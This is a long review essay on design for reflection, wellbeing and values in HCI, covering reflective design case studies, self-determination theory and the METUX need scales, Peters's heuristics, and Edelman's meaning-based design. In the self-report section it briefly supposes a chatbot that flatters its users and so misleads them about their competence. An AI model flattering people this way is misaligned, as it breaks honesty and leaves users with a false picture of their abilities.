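Reflective design drew on critical design as well as critical technical practice. Critical design, which Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby developed, uses objects to criticise the values of consumer culture. The Dawn Chorus, a speculative design by Bill Gaver and Heather Martin, is a bird feeder that trains birds to sing its owner's favourite songs. It takes human dominance over animals to an extreme to make people think about it. However, people may miss the irony and either dismiss the feeder as ridiculous or take it as support for the attitude it is meant to question.

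Gaver's later approach, ludic design, is gentler. It treats people as playful and curious, and encourages them to reflect through using an object. In a Dutch housing project with a reputation for crime, designers installed benches that displayed slogans written by elderly residents. People welcomed the benches, which gave a richer picture of the neighbourhood than its reputation did. Sengers and colleagues liked that this approach included users without preaching to them.

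Sengers and colleagues also drew on Donald Schön's idea of reflection-in-action, which is thinking that happens during an activity. For instance, an architect working on a drawing may notice something unexpected in it and see the whole problem differently. Surprise often triggers such reflection, so the researchers want designers to create surprises instead of waiting for them, but not to use pop-up windows that suggest people reflect.

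### Visitors' comments and imprints in the museum

The first of their two case studies took place in art museums. Boehner and Sengers, working with Geri Gay, noticed that designers of museum technology usually tried to "optimise" a visit by supplying more information or tailoring it to the visitor, and paid much less attention to the social, emotional and spiritual sides of walking through a gallery among other people.

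The researchers first added a channel to a handheld guide so that visitors could leave comments alongside the curator's. Visitors commented little and with some reserve. When the researchers asked people why they hadn't commented, they often gave answers like "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Visitors had learned to see themselves as novices, and giving them a place to write was not enough to change this.

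The next designs built on things visitors already did. In one, everybody who borrowed a guide designed a personal mark, called an imprint, which the guide left with each object they selected to learn about. Later visitors could ask who else had visited an object, as well as who had made it. One person found a single imprint at an object and wondered if the other visitor was a kindred spirit.

The imprints illustrate several strategies that Sengers and colleagues recommend. Designers should give users "license to participate", here by attaching something strange to the familiar act of choosing what to look at. They should also show people the information collected from them, which museums normally keep for curators to study. And they should leave room for interpretation. An imprint does not show why somebody stopped at an object, so the next visitor has to wonder. A more ambiguous design represented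 the collective mood in the museum with a picture of clouds.

Sengers and colleagues argue that participatory design or value sensitive design would not have led to this project, because visitors or curators would first have had to ask for a different experience. This is a little unfair to value sensitive design, whose conceptual investigations can raise values that no stakeholder has mentioned. The researchers also learned about visitors' lack of confidence by asking them, though they knew to ask only after people had ignored the comment channel. The case supports a moderate version of their claim, that people may be able to describe an assumption once a new design has exposed it. The researchers give no visitor numbers, however, and some people may have left no comment because they were busy looking at the art.

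### The Virtual Intimate Object

Kaye led the second case study, on how a device could help couples in long-distance relationships communicate intimacy. Three of the authors had been in such relationships and used their own experience in the design. This follows another of their principles, that designers should examine what they personally bring to a project. The team also interviewed couples in depth and asked them to sketch devices they would like.

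Most communication devices become more valuable as more people have them. The team reversed this assumption by designing for exactly two people, and reduced the message to one bit. Each partner installed the Virtual Intimate Object, a small circle in the taskbar of a Windows computer. When one partner clicked the circle, the other's turned bright red. The colour faded quickly at first, then slowly, and disappeared after twelve hours unless the first partner clicked again.

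Five couples tried it and filled in logbooks every day. They answered practical questions, such as what they would change about the software, but also described what sound the object would make and drew their ideal version. Participants rated how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting it was on a seven-point scale, then invented two measures of their own. One person's measure was whether it was "driving us apart", which they rated four out of seven. The researchers thought this mild rating let the participant express doubt without causing offence.

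The logbook also invited criticism of the study itself. When asked to give the researchers a name, one participant suggested "Mysterious Watchers" and another "Intimacy Dream Team". Someone else accused the researchers of creating computer dependency and marketing it to the public. Inviting such criticism reflects the principle that a technology should leave users free to doubt it, reject it or use it for something else.

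At least some couples used the object heavily, which the researchers counted as a success by numerical standards. But the researchers also took sceptical answers as a sign that they had encouraged reflection. If a couple had given up after two days and written a thoughtful page about feeling watched, that might have counted as a success too. Heavy use is ambiguous, as other engagement metrics are, since people may click out of affection or because their partner will notice if they don't.

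The pilot also can't separate the effects of the circle from those of the logbook. Answering daily questions about a relationship would make many people think about it, even without the red circle. The researchers came to see the logbook as part of the experience and wanted to study its effects separately. A couple could also understand their habits better without being happier, or enjoy the red circle without questioning anything. Sengers and colleagues consider critical reflection crucial to freedom and quality of life, but these two small, unfinished projects do not test that belief.

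They acknowledged much of this. Their strategies suggest many possible designs without showing which is best, and a system that users are free to reinterpret has no benchmark fixed in advance. They still wanted to be able to tell when a design had failed, and said that methods for this were under development.

One attempt was Affector, a video link between the offices of two friends, which altered the picture according to sensor readings. The friends helped to design it, used it and kept diaries, and a third collaborator questioned them as an outside evaluator. The aim was partly to answer the worry that, if a design can have many meanings, there are no standards for judging it. Gaver's team later gave a clearer answer by publishing an account of a failed household device, the Home Health Monitor, which they had deliberately made ambiguous. It proved almost impossible to interpret and almost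 completely uninteresting. Open-ended designs can therefore fail in ways that researchers recognise, although a design that holds people's interest may still do them no good.

### When researchers hide their purpose

Khovanskaya and colleagues found another problem when they re-examined three of their own projects. In each, the researchers had kept some of their aims from participants to avoid influencing the results.

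The first was a tool that displayed patterns of language in political news. Regular readers of political coverage used it for at least eight weeks during the 2012 US election campaign. The researchers hoped it would make them reflect on how journalists frame issues, but many used it as a "bias detector" to separate factual reporting from opinion. The intended reflection was rarer. This result is open to interpretation because the tool was based on the theory that there are no unframed facts. Readers who believed in neutral reporting may have thought hard about the news and disagreed with that theory.

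The second project displayed people's web browsing data in strange ways, sometimes with deliberate malfunctions, to make them question self-tracking. Some participants became sceptical, but some of them also imagined using the tool to improve their browsing habits. In the third, the researchers put up posters at a farmers' market that proposed provocative changes, such as ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to direct the crowd. The posters did not name the university. Some visitors thought the market's management was proposing the changes and complained, and the management later declined to take part in any more "surveys".

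The researchers describe their position as a double bind. If they explained a tool's purpose, any reflection might come from the explanation rather than the tool. If they didn't, people had little to guide them toward the intended reflection. For the news tool, they suggest explaining the idea of framing first and then studying how people use the tool to explore it. This would give up some experimental control but make it easier for participants to reflect in the way the tool was meant to encourage.

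### Later evidence on designing for reflection

Later researchers took up reflection as a goal, but seldom in the critical sense that Sengers and colleagues intended. *Revisiting Reflection in HCI* (Bentvelzen, Woźniak and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 papers on systems designed to encourage reflection. Of these, 14 used a specific definition from earlier work, three wrote their own working definition, 17 only implied a definition and 18 had none. Schön's definition was the most common, used in six papers, and one paper used the definition by Sengers and colleagues.

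Most of the papers did not measure reflection itself. One study tested a software agent that asked reflective questions. It measured how much people liked the agent, how stressful they found the task, and their confidence and performance in building electronic prototypes. A person could do well on all of these measures without questioning any assumptions. Bentvelzen and colleagues found no standard measure of reflection.

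Several researchers have tried to define reflection more clearly. *Reflective Informatics* (Baumer, 2015) divides it into breakdown, inquiry and transformation. Fleck and Fitzpatrick divide it into five levels, from revisiting an event to critical reflection. These distinctions matter because a system can help people with the early stages without helping them reach the later ones.

Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, examined 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and found that only 12 helped people question or rethink what had happened. Another 64 only helped people recall or describe it, and 58 did not aim at reflection at all. None of the 12 were among the 19 slow, playful and experience-centred designs, the tradition in which Akhtar places reflective design. These designs let people wonder but gave them little help in moving from noticing something to questioning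 it.

The systems that let users control the pace also had more of the other features that Akhtar considers good for reflection. They scored 5.7 out of 12 on average, compared with 3.8 when the system set the pace. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so the figures do not describe the field as a whole. They also do not measure how much anybody reflected.

More reflection is not always better for the person doing it. Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026), in *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, summarise evidence that self-tracking can cause emotional strain, that calorie-counting apps have worsened disordered eating, and that too much reflection can become rumination, a cycle of negative thoughts. They attribute some of these problems to a narrow idea of reflection, in which an individual reviews data to improve. After interviewing 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners,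 they propose an alternative that gives more weight to stillness, the body and relationships with others.

Sengers and colleagues had already rejected the idea that reflection is purely intellectual, but they drew on Western critical theory and did not use Buddhist or other Eastern traditions. Their approach also has no obvious safeguard against rumination, since a person can become aware of a painful assumption and be unable to do anything about it. Small design choices may help. In a study of unmet fitness goals that Bentvelzen and colleagues describe, bar graphs offered more potential for reflection, while multicoloured charts triggered more rumination.

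## Positive computing and psychological wellbeing

Positive computing makes psychological wellbeing the goal, so a product that leaves its users ruminating has failed, even if they have learned a lot about themselves. In *The Book*, on their Positive Computing website, the engineer Calvo and the designer Peters say their 2014 book aims to bring together knowledge from psychology, philosophy and HCI so that designers can support wellbeing rigorously.

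Calvo and Peters argue that much of the research needed to design for wellbeing already exists. Psychologists have spent decades studying what helps people flourish and have developed questionnaires to measure it. A design team can therefore choose a factor that contributes to wellbeing, design for it and test whether the product made a difference. Calvo and Peters call these factors determinants of wellbeing, and the ones in their book include positive emotions, motivation and engagement, self-awareness, mindfulness, resilience, gratitude, empathy, compassion and altruism.

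Calvo and Peters distinguish three levels of ambition:

- Preventing harm: designers treat damage to wellbeing as an error that they should fix. For example, Kushlev and Dunn found that people were more stressed when they could check their email more times a day, so the makers of an email program might deliver messages in batches.
- Actively supporting wellbeing: the product has another purpose, but its designers also try to support wellbeing. A word processor's "focus view", which hides everything except the bare essentials for writing, helps people keep their attention where they want it.
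- Building dedicated technology: the product exists to improve wellbeing, as a mindfulness app or a gratitude journal does.

These levels require different evidence. The email program only has to avoid making people more stressed, but a mindfulness app has to improve its users' wellbeing.

### From determinants to three basic needs

Four years later, Calvo and Peters thought that designers needed something more practical. In a paper with the psychologist Richard Ryan, they acknowledged that nobody had yet identified clear design features that support the determinants. They also wrote that neither positive computing nor similar frameworks helped designers to tell healthy engagement from addictive engagement. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, turned to self-determination theory, which Ryan had developed with Edward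 Deci. According to this theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- Autonomy: acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values.
- Competence: feeling able and effective.
- Relatedness: feeling connected to other people and having a sense of belonging.

Under the theory, a need is basic only if satisfying it is rewarding in itself and helps people flourish, frustrating it leads to negative experiences, and this holds across cultures and stages of life. Other researchers had listed popularity as a need. Peters and colleagues disagree, because they think people sometimes want popularity as a way to feel connected and competent. They treat compassion, one of the determinants in the 2014 book, as a result of satisfying the three needs.

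Autonomy means acting in ways one endorses, though it is easily confused with independence or control. A patient who gladly leaves a decision to a doctor she trusts is therefore acting autonomously. The theory also uses autonomy to distinguish between kinds of motivation. Someone may do dull physiotherapy exercises willingly because he wants to walk without pain, or only because an insurer will fine him if he stops. According to Peters and colleagues, the first motivation is nearly as good for wellbeing as enjoying the exercises would be, but the second is not.

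In a meta-analysis of 128 studies, Deci and two colleagues found that rewards for taking part in an activity, finishing it or performing well weakened people's intrinsic motivation, their interest in the activity for its own sake, while positive feedback strengthened it. These findings matter for apps that hand out points and badges.

### The six spheres of METUX

Peters and colleagues built these ideas into the METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) model. It distinguishes between "spheres", the parts of life in which a technology can affect the three needs. For example, "supporting autonomy" could mean letting people customise a piece of software, or providing a self-driving car that lets someone with impaired vision travel alone. Friedman's 1996 article on value sensitive design identified features of software that support or hinder autonomy, but Peters and colleagues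 think that it dealt only with the direct effects of using a system.

| Sphere | What it covers | Example: a fitness band |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Deciding to get the technology | Buying the band |
| Interface | Using its controls and displays | Finding today's heart rate on the screen |
| Task | Doing something specific with it | Counting steps |
| Behaviour | The wider activity it is meant to support | Exercising |
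| Life | The user's life as a whole | Feeling better because of regular exercise |
| Society | Everyone, including people who don't use it | Better health across a population |

In the adoption sphere, designers find out whether people chose the technology willingly and expect to be able to use it. This would help with the carpenter who joined a social network only to find work, because she would probably give different reasons for joining than her neighbour would. Need satisfaction may also help predict adoption. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* cites research in which it predicted people's acceptance of a technology well, even compared with the technology's usefulness and ease of use.

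At the interface, poor usability frustrates users' needs for autonomy and competence. Relatedness matters less here, and a social feature can do harm. For example, a "share" button in a private journal may make people less honest with themselves.

The task and behaviour spheres are easy to confuse. Someone may become very good at entering appointments in a calendar program (the task) without feeling any more in control of her time (the behaviour). Seeing the whole week in bright colours may even make her feel overwhelmed.

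Most products have little effect on life as a whole. Peters and colleagues give the example of a superbly designed egg timer, which could make someone feel more capable in the kitchen but wouldn't measurably change their satisfaction with life. They expect more from a product intended to change people's lives. A video program for people with chronic pain has not succeeded if its users do the exercises regularly but still can't drive or sleep comfortably.

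The society sphere includes people known in value sensitive design as indirect stakeholders, such as taxi drivers who lose their income to self-driving cars. Peters and colleagues suggest measuring the wellbeing of whole populations, but accept that effects on society are by far the hardest to assess. A national survey could show that wellbeing had fallen, but attributing the change to one product would be very difficult.

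### A puzzle game that crowds out the rest of life

The spheres are most useful when a product has opposite effects in different parts of a person's life. Peters and colleagues give the example of a casual game. Suppose a nurse installs a puzzle game to relax on the bus home. She feels competent because the puzzles get harder at the right pace, and autonomous because she can choose which one to try next. She gives the game five stars.

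A few weeks later she is playing until one in the morning on nights when she meant to sleep, and she has stopped phoning her sister. The game still satisfies her needs while she plays, but in her life as a whole she has less autonomy, because she isn't spending her evenings as she wants to, and less relatedness, because she is neglecting someone she loves. If the designers surveyed her only during play, they would conclude that the game was good for her and might try to make it more absorbing.

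Peters and colleagues say it is always safe to design for the three needs, because nobody complains of feeling too competent or too willing to act. The nurse doesn't feel too competent either, but she gets so much of her sense of competence from one source that it displaces other things. The claim is reassuring only if designers also measure whether the needs are met beyond the interface.

Some evidence suggests that people recognise this pattern in themselves. Bennett and Mekler (2024) analysed 497 experiences of using technology and identified five profiles of motivation, including compulsive use that the users themselves considered unhealthy. The 2026 review *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use* concludes that technologies such as social media and games can both satisfy and frustrate the need for autonomy.

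### Measuring needs on Facebook, TikTok, Blackboard and Moodle

Peters and colleagues published questionnaires for several of the spheres in 2018, but described them as first versions. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres* (2023), Burnell, Peters and colleagues revised the scales for the interface, task, behaviour and life spheres. They measured need satisfaction and frustration separately, because an app can fail to support someone's friendships without harming them.

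People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement about autonomy at the interface is that the user can customise Facebook to suit their needs. One about autonomy in life is that Facebook "makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me".

The researchers first tried the scales on 353 people, either Facebook users or university students using online learning platforms. They then surveyed 1,221 people, about 300 for each of four technologies: Facebook, TikTok, and the learning platforms Blackboard and Moodle. The average age was 28, and about two-thirds were women. Participants also gave the technology a star rating, said how satisfied they were with it and whether they would recommend it, and completed a standard usability questionnaire. Afterwards the researchers shortened the scales to three statements for each kind of satisfaction or frustration.

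Several results suggest that the scales measure what they should. Feeling competent at the interface had a correlation of 0.76 with the usability score. The social media apps scored higher for relatedness in life, and the learning platforms for competence.

People whose needs were better satisfied also gave better ratings. The correlation between autonomy and star ratings was 0.45 at the interface and 0.40 in life as a whole. Frustrated autonomy in life was only weakly correlated with star ratings (−0.19) and willingness to recommend (−0.14). A company that relied on reviews would therefore learn very little about whether its product was keeping people from what matters to them. Visit counts wouldn't help much either, because how often people used a technology was at most weakly related to their needs.

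Burnell and colleagues also looked for people like the nurse. The table gives the percentage of users who scored above the midpoint for both satisfaction of a need at the interface and frustration of that need in life.

| Technology | Autonomy | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 9 | 7 |
| Facebook | 5 | 10 |
| Blackboard | 5 | 3 |
| Moodle | 3 | 4 |

This is direct evidence that the conflict occurs, but the numbers are small. Nine per cent of the TikTok group is fewer than 30 people, and a score just above the midpoint is enough to count. Blackboard has the same figure for autonomy as Facebook, although probably few students browse Blackboard compulsively. Some students may resent the time their coursework takes, and some of the overlap may be random variation in how people answer.

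The team then considered all the scores together to test which spheres best predicted overall satisfaction. For the learning platforms, only need satisfaction at the interface predicted it. For Facebook and TikTok, people were more satisfied if the app met their needs in keeping up with friends and family but, oddly, also if it frustrated their needs in the same activity. The simple correlations between this frustration and overall satisfaction were negative, at −0.28 for TikTok and −0.27 for Facebook, so the researchers suspect that overlap between the scales produced a statistical artefact. They are probably right, but the same overlap makes the rest of this comparison between spheres harder to trust.

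The study included only people who still used the technology in question. It left out anyone who had already deleted TikTok because it took over their evenings, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate frustration.

### Peters's fifteen heuristics

A questionnaire can show that a product frustrates a need, but the team must still decide what to change. *Wellbeing Supportive Design* (Peters, 2022) offers fifteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, with thirty strategies for applying them. Peters based them on research into which features of a situation support the three needs, much of it from education, sport, healthcare and psychotherapy. The table summarises the heuristics in a 2021 draft, which has fourteen, nine of them for autonomy.

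| Need | Advice to designers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Follow good practice for usability and accessibility; understand users' feelings, values and goals; give reasons for requests; offer choices that matter to users, with the information to make them; avoid controlling language; use rewards as feedback; protect users' attention | A phone lets its owner share some photos with an app instead of the whole library |
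| Competence | Set a suitable level of challenge; give feedback on what people do, not on who they are; show them how to improve | Tax software breaks a return into small steps |
| Relatedness | Support caring connections with others; support a sense of belonging to something larger | A website tells reviewers how many people their review helped |

EQ Clinic, a program that teaches medical students to communicate with patients, applies research on motivation to the design of its feedback. This research suggests that people respond badly to feedback that feels like control or judgement, so after a practice interview the program gives students facts such as "you were talking about 70% of the time". Its designers decided against a message like "You're talking too much" because the student and teacher are better placed to interpret the figure. For example, the patient may have needed a long explanation.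 Working out what the figure means is also part of learning.

Applying the heuristics takes judgement because similar messages can have different effects. Peters suggests that telling a knitter how many other knitters are online can create a sense of belonging, but warns that telling a shopper how many other customers are viewing an item can feel like manipulation. To help with such cases, Peters lists signs of frustration that designers can listen for when people describe a product. "Nagging" and "intrusive" suggest a problem with autonomy, "overwhelming" a problem with competence, and "lonely" a problem with relatedness.

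The needs can also conflict in the short term. Asking for informed consent respects a person's autonomy but adds an inconvenient step, as researchers found in the value sensitive design project on cookies. Peters has no formula for such trade-offs and recommends that teams negotiate them, preferably with a range of stakeholders. Some of the advice, such as protecting users' attention, may conflict with a company's business model.

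Peters notes that usability guidelines came mainly from hundreds of tests with users, whereas these heuristics apply findings from other fields to technology, and expects testing to change them. The heuristics are now part of a free set of checklists, cards and workshop materials. According to Positive Computing's *Wellbeing Supportive Design Toolkit*, more than 100 designers and researchers have tested the set. That is a reasonable test of whether professionals can use the materials, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting products improve wellbeing.

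### Causes, correlations and self-report

Some of the evidence for designing around needs comes from experiments. Peng and colleagues built an exercise game with features they could turn on and off. Players enjoyed the game more when they could customise their character and when the difficulty adapted to their performance. The researchers linked the first effect to autonomy and the second to competence. In another experiment, Sheldon and Filak changed only the wording that people saw while learning a game. Wording that supported the three needs improved their mood, motivation and performance.

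These results are good evidence that design can affect how people feel and perform during an activity. The claim that technology can improve a person's life is harder to test, and much of the evidence for it is correlational. For example, Burke and colleagues found that Facebook users who exchanged messages and comments with friends were less lonely, while those who mostly browsed were lonelier. Browsing may make people lonely, or lonely people may browse more. Burnell and colleagues accept that their study has the same limitation, since people who already like a technology may credit it with satisfying their needs. They also did not measure wellbeing itself.

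Peters and colleagues suggest measuring people's needs before they start using a product and again after three, six and twelve months. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because a lot can change in someone's life in a year for reasons unrelated to the product.

Self-report causes a different problem. Burnell and colleagues relied on what people remembered, and recommend asking them repeatedly during daily life instead. Even an accurate report of a feeling may not be enough. If a language app praises every answer, its learners might feel highly competent and still be unable to order lunch in the language. A chatbot that flatters its users could mislead them in a similar way. Peters and colleagues recommend also measuring practical results, such as weight loss or control of symptoms. For the language app, a short speaking test would show whether learners can speak the language.

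### The field's own assessment

Ballou, Deterding and colleagues (2022), who use self-determination theory in HCI themselves, called the field's use of it superficial and disjointed across areas such as games, health and learning. The group, which included Calvo and Peters, organised a workshop to agree on a research agenda. Positive Computing's *CHI 2022 Workshop* lists the resulting paper, *Self-determination theory in HCI: Advancing the field* (Ballou, Peters and colleagues, 2026).

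Reviews of particular areas support this criticism. Tyack and Mekler (2024), in *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research*, examined 259 works on games and found that many applied the theory only superficially. Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024), in *Designing for Sustained Motivation*, reviewed 15 papers on technologies for changing behaviour. They note that these products often fail to produce lasting change and sometimes backfire. Researchers had more often used the theory to keep people engaged with the technology than to help them change the behaviour it targeted. This is a serious failing in a field that turned to the theory partly to get beyond engagement. METUX was designed to expose this confusion between using an exercise app and exercising.

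### Universal needs and personal meaning

Designers can use one questionnaire for everybody only if everybody has the same needs. Peters cites studies that tested the theory across four cultures and across eight. Peters concludes that the three needs are essential everywhere, although people satisfy them in different ways and may value them differently. The founders of value sensitive design take a similar view of some values, such as privacy.

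This is fairly good evidence that the needs are widespread, but weaker evidence that the list is complete. Psychologists are still studying other candidates, including beneficence, the sense of having a positive effect on other people. The evidence for the METUX scales is narrower than the evidence for the theory, because Burnell and colleagues tested the scales on a young, well-educated sample and only for social media and learning platforms.

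Even if the needs are universal, a score for them leaves out most of what makes a person's life meaningful to them. Imagine two women who both give Facebook six out of seven for relatedness. One runs a group for parents whose children have died, and she values being able to stay with someone's grief without trying to fix it. The other swaps jokes with cousins in three countries. If Facebook redesigned its groups to encourage short, cheerful replies, the second woman might be delighted and the first might leave. Designers would see this difference in the scores only after the change, and they couldn't tell from the scores why it had happened.

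Self-determination theory allows for these differences, since it defines autonomy partly as acting in line with one's own values. But the scales measure how far a technology lets people do what matters to them, without recording what that is. Peters's heuristics partly make up for this because they include having designers learn about users' values and goals through interviews, workshops and observation. They offer much less guidance on what to ask in the interviews, or how to record the answers so that a designer could build something from them.

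## Meaning-based design and the ways people want to live

Meaning-based design is largely a method for asking people what matters to them and recording the answers precisely enough to design from. A designer using it would interview both of the women who gave Facebook six out of seven for relatedness. One might talk about noticing when a grieving parent wants company more than advice, and the other about saving up odd stories that will make her cousins laugh. Edelman would call each of these a source of meaning and expect them to need different designs.

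The method rests on a definition of values that Edelman worked out while looking for something to replace revealed preference.

### What a replacement for revealed preference must do

The carpenter who joined a social network only to find work is one example of how choices can mislead. Edelman adds that sellers can misinform people or exploit misplaced hopes. Sometimes people buy something only to keep up with their neighbours, or because they can no longer organise a better solution together.

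Although critics have made such points for decades, economists and software companies still rely on choices. Edelman argues that this is because choices are unusually good data. They are detailed, plentiful and easy to check. They are also "battle-tested", since they show what people do when they can't have everything. A survey that asked people to rate their values from one to seven wouldn't show this, because people could give every value a seven.

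Edelman therefore keeps choices as evidence but also collects information on how a person came to consider the options and why they look for options of that kind.

### Attentional policies

Revealed preference takes a person's options as given. Edelman gives the example of making a witty remark to colleagues. An observer could record that he preferred this remark to his second-best joke, or to saying nothing. But he had the jokes to choose from only because he had decided earlier to look out for witty things to say. He thinks that decision reveals more about him than his choice of remark.

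He calls the result of such a decision an attentional policy, which is a criterion that a person regularly attends to when making a certain kind of choice. His textbook example is shopping for tomorrow's breakfast. As he walks through the supermarket, his attention moves between four things:

- what each item costs, because money is tight this month
- how filling it is, because he works better after a filling breakfast
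- how he will feel after eating it
- whether the taste will pull him out of his morning routine and make him stop to appreciate it.

An observer could partly check this list by watching where he looked and what he put back on the shelf, and could also find out when each policy began. He may have started to consider cost when he remembered his bank balance at the door, but he started years ago to consider how food makes him feel.

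An attentional policy has to be more specific than a word like "honesty". One honest person attends to how they feel about each subject and lets the feeling show. Another watches for false impressions their words might create and corrects them. These two could easily find each other evasive or tactless.

Policies also compete, because attention is limited. Edelman would like to be kind, precise, calm and as graceful as a dancer all at once, but if he is looking for something witty to say, he will miss chances to be some of these. This is why he thinks attentional policies are battle-tested, as choices are.

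An interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy. A person who says they try to be vulnerable should be able to recall recent opportunities, including some they didn't take. They should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for instance, doesn't try to be vulnerable with his father, or when giving directions to a stranger. Asking about such cases should reveal a good deal of wishful thinking, although a fluent storyteller might still answer convincingly.

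### Instrumental and constitutive judgements

Cost is on the breakfast list, but few people would call it a source of meaning. Edelman separates the meaningful policies from the rest by looking at the judgement that led a person to adopt each one.

An instrumental judgement is about cause and effect. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. Constitutive judgements, by contrast, are about parts and wholes. In Edelman's example, someone decides to be more honest with friends and tells one of them about a personal struggle. The friendship becomes closer, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. The person treats these benefits as evidence that honesty is part of any friendship they would want to have.

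Edelman can apply this distinction to his breakfast by asking whether his life would be diminished if he never attended to one of the four criteria again. He could stop thinking about price or how filling the food was without diminishing his life, but not about taste or how he felt after eating. Attending to taste and attending to how he feels are therefore constitutive attentional policies, which is what he means by values. Klingefjord and colleagues later kept this definition, under which a policy is constitutive if the person considers that kind of attention part of living well.

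Constitutive judgements save effort. Someone who has concluded that honesty is part of friendship doesn't have to weigh its pros and cons in every conversation. These judgements are also more stable than instrumental policies, which lose their point once they stop producing the intended result. People reconsider a constitutive judgement only if they start to think they misread the overall pattern.

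Edelman proposes several questions for telling the two apart in an interview.

| Question | Answer that suggests an instrumental policy | Answer that suggests a constitutive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this a wise thing to attend to? | A few reasons that point to one outcome | Many loosely connected reasons, with a sense that there are more to discover |
| What if those reasons no longer applied? | The person would gladly attend to something else | The person would carry on |
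| What if a clone could do it, or a machine could secure the outcome? | The person would hand it over | The person would keep it for themselves |
| Where is your attention while you do it? | Partly on whether it is working | Wholly on the activity |

Most drivers would let a clone watch the road for them, but few people would send a clone to hear a friend's troubles, even if the clone would comfort the friend just as well.

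Edelman says the answers to these questions almost always agree, but he is reporting his own experience and gives no figures. Exceptions are easy to think of. A father who changes the dressing on his daughter's burn keeps checking whether it is healing, so he answers the last question much as the driver does, but he might still refuse to let a clone do it.

The definition excludes tastes, as well as some things that people ordinarily call values, such as political causes and ideas about how everyone should behave. In *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, an October 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Edelman says that somebody who prefers vanilla to chocolate doesn't want to learn about a wiser flavour. But a manager who isn't yet good at hiring might welcome a mentor who has a better sense of what to look for in candidates.

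Edelman changed how he chooses colleagues. He used to look for brilliance, effectiveness and a sense of play. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about taking part in the same long-term trends, which felt meaningful, and he began to look for that shared excitement first. His teams now seem to stay together longer, but he says he would keep hiring this way even if they didn't.

The same distinction can help describe an institution. A scientist's constitutive policies might include intellectual humility, but not what the scientist does only to get tenure or citations. A university that wanted to protect good science could use a list of these policies to see which parts of the work its incentives were crowding out.

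### Janet's job and meaningful choice

Edelman then returns to choices and imagines Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She explains that the job is the only way to feed her children, that she would feel terrible guilt if she turned it down, and that the authorities might take the children away. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family.

On the usual reading, Janet has revealed that she prefers this job to her alternatives. Edelman's interviewer would also find out whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet, by asking when it matters to her and how she came to think so. Then they would ask what options she found during her search. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, the options should be varied, perhaps including a training course or sharing a house with her sister, whereas the list should be narrower if she was desperate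 for any job that would pay for food.

In the first case, her choice expresses her values, and Edelman calls it a meaningful choice. In the second, her situation has mostly determined her choice. If she has revealed any preference, it is for a better situation where she could choose by her values.

Edelman wants welfare economics, recommender systems and collective decision methods such as voting to count only meaningful choices. A company could then no longer improve its results by taking away people's alternatives. A choice that wasn't meaningful would still provide information, because an interviewer could ask whether the person wished their situation had been different. He thinks the answers could also enter the calculation, though he isn't sure how.

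This last part raises a problem that needs an answer before anyone uses the proposal. Poor people face the most pressure when they choose, so a system that counted only meaningful choices would tend to ignore them. Janet doesn't like the job but needs the wage, and a government that disregarded her choice might let the company close. The number of options she found is also hard to interpret as evidence, because in a town with one employer, even a search guided entirely by her values could turn up very little.

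### Interviews and values cards

The 2021 draft outlines what an interviewer could ask, but doesn't claim that anyone could run such interviews on the scale a recommender system would need. Edelman's textbook and course applied the ideas to smaller projects, such as apps, meetings, dinner parties and funeral rituals. The School for Social Design, which taught the course, divides the work into practices of empathy, imagination and argumentation. Students spend the first month learning to interview people and write down their values.

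The interviewers look for evidence of people's values in their emotions, life changes, and moments that felt especially meaningful or meaningless. In a draft lecture, *Weaving the Social Fabric*, Edelman suggests that anger can mean something is blocking a way a person wants to live. Sadness can mean that this way of living has become distant, and gratitude can mean that something has brought it closer.

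When asked about their values, people often describe goals, fears or social pressures. The worksheet *Mic check* deals with this by giving them sentences to complete. In one, the person pushes themselves to be something in order to reach a goal or avoid a fear. In another, people are used to the person being a certain way and would be disappointed by a change. A third says the world would be better if everyone were more like this. Someone could write "honest" in all three, but it wouldn't be a value in Edelman's sense in any of them. The sentences that do indicate a value start from the person's own experience.

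The interviewer writes the result on a values card, which gives the value a title and lists what a person attends to when living by it. In the lecture, the bottom of the card also describes the kind of meaning people feel. Edelman compares two cards that a less careful team might both have labelled "vulnerability", although a person living by either one would do badly in a setting suited to the other. The first is about speaking up when you have mixed feelings. A person who lives by it attends to those feelings and to how others might react, and needs time to reflect alone, then a chance to share with people who won't be upset. The second is about mutual support within a group. A person who lives by it looks for friends who notice when they are struggling, and needs a more sociable setting in which people take turns looking after each other.

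The team can also test a design against the card by asking whether people who use the design can attend to the things on the card and make choices based on them. In meaning-based design, the definition of a value is supposed to come from the person being interviewed, whereas in value sensitive design the interviewer arrives with a working definition.

### Hard steps

A values card describes a way of living but doesn't explain why it is easy in some places and hard in others. To explain this, designers look for actions that living by the value requires and that some environments make difficult. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Introducing Hard Steps* calls these actions hard steps.

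One example is a conversation in which the narrator gives his friend Anne honest feedback. The conversation is short, but it has a long backstory. He had to meet her, find out that she cared about honesty, and build a history of mutual support. He also had to work out what he felt and find a quiet room away from the party. The chapter's main claim is that most social designs fail in this backstory. For example, a workplace may encourage honest feedback but give nobody the time or privacy to prepare for it.

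Hard steps fall into four overlapping types: getting information, reflecting and making decisions, creating a mood or setting, and developing a relationship. A designer finds the hard steps by writing an extremely detailed story about a time when they managed to live by the value in a situation like the one they are designing.

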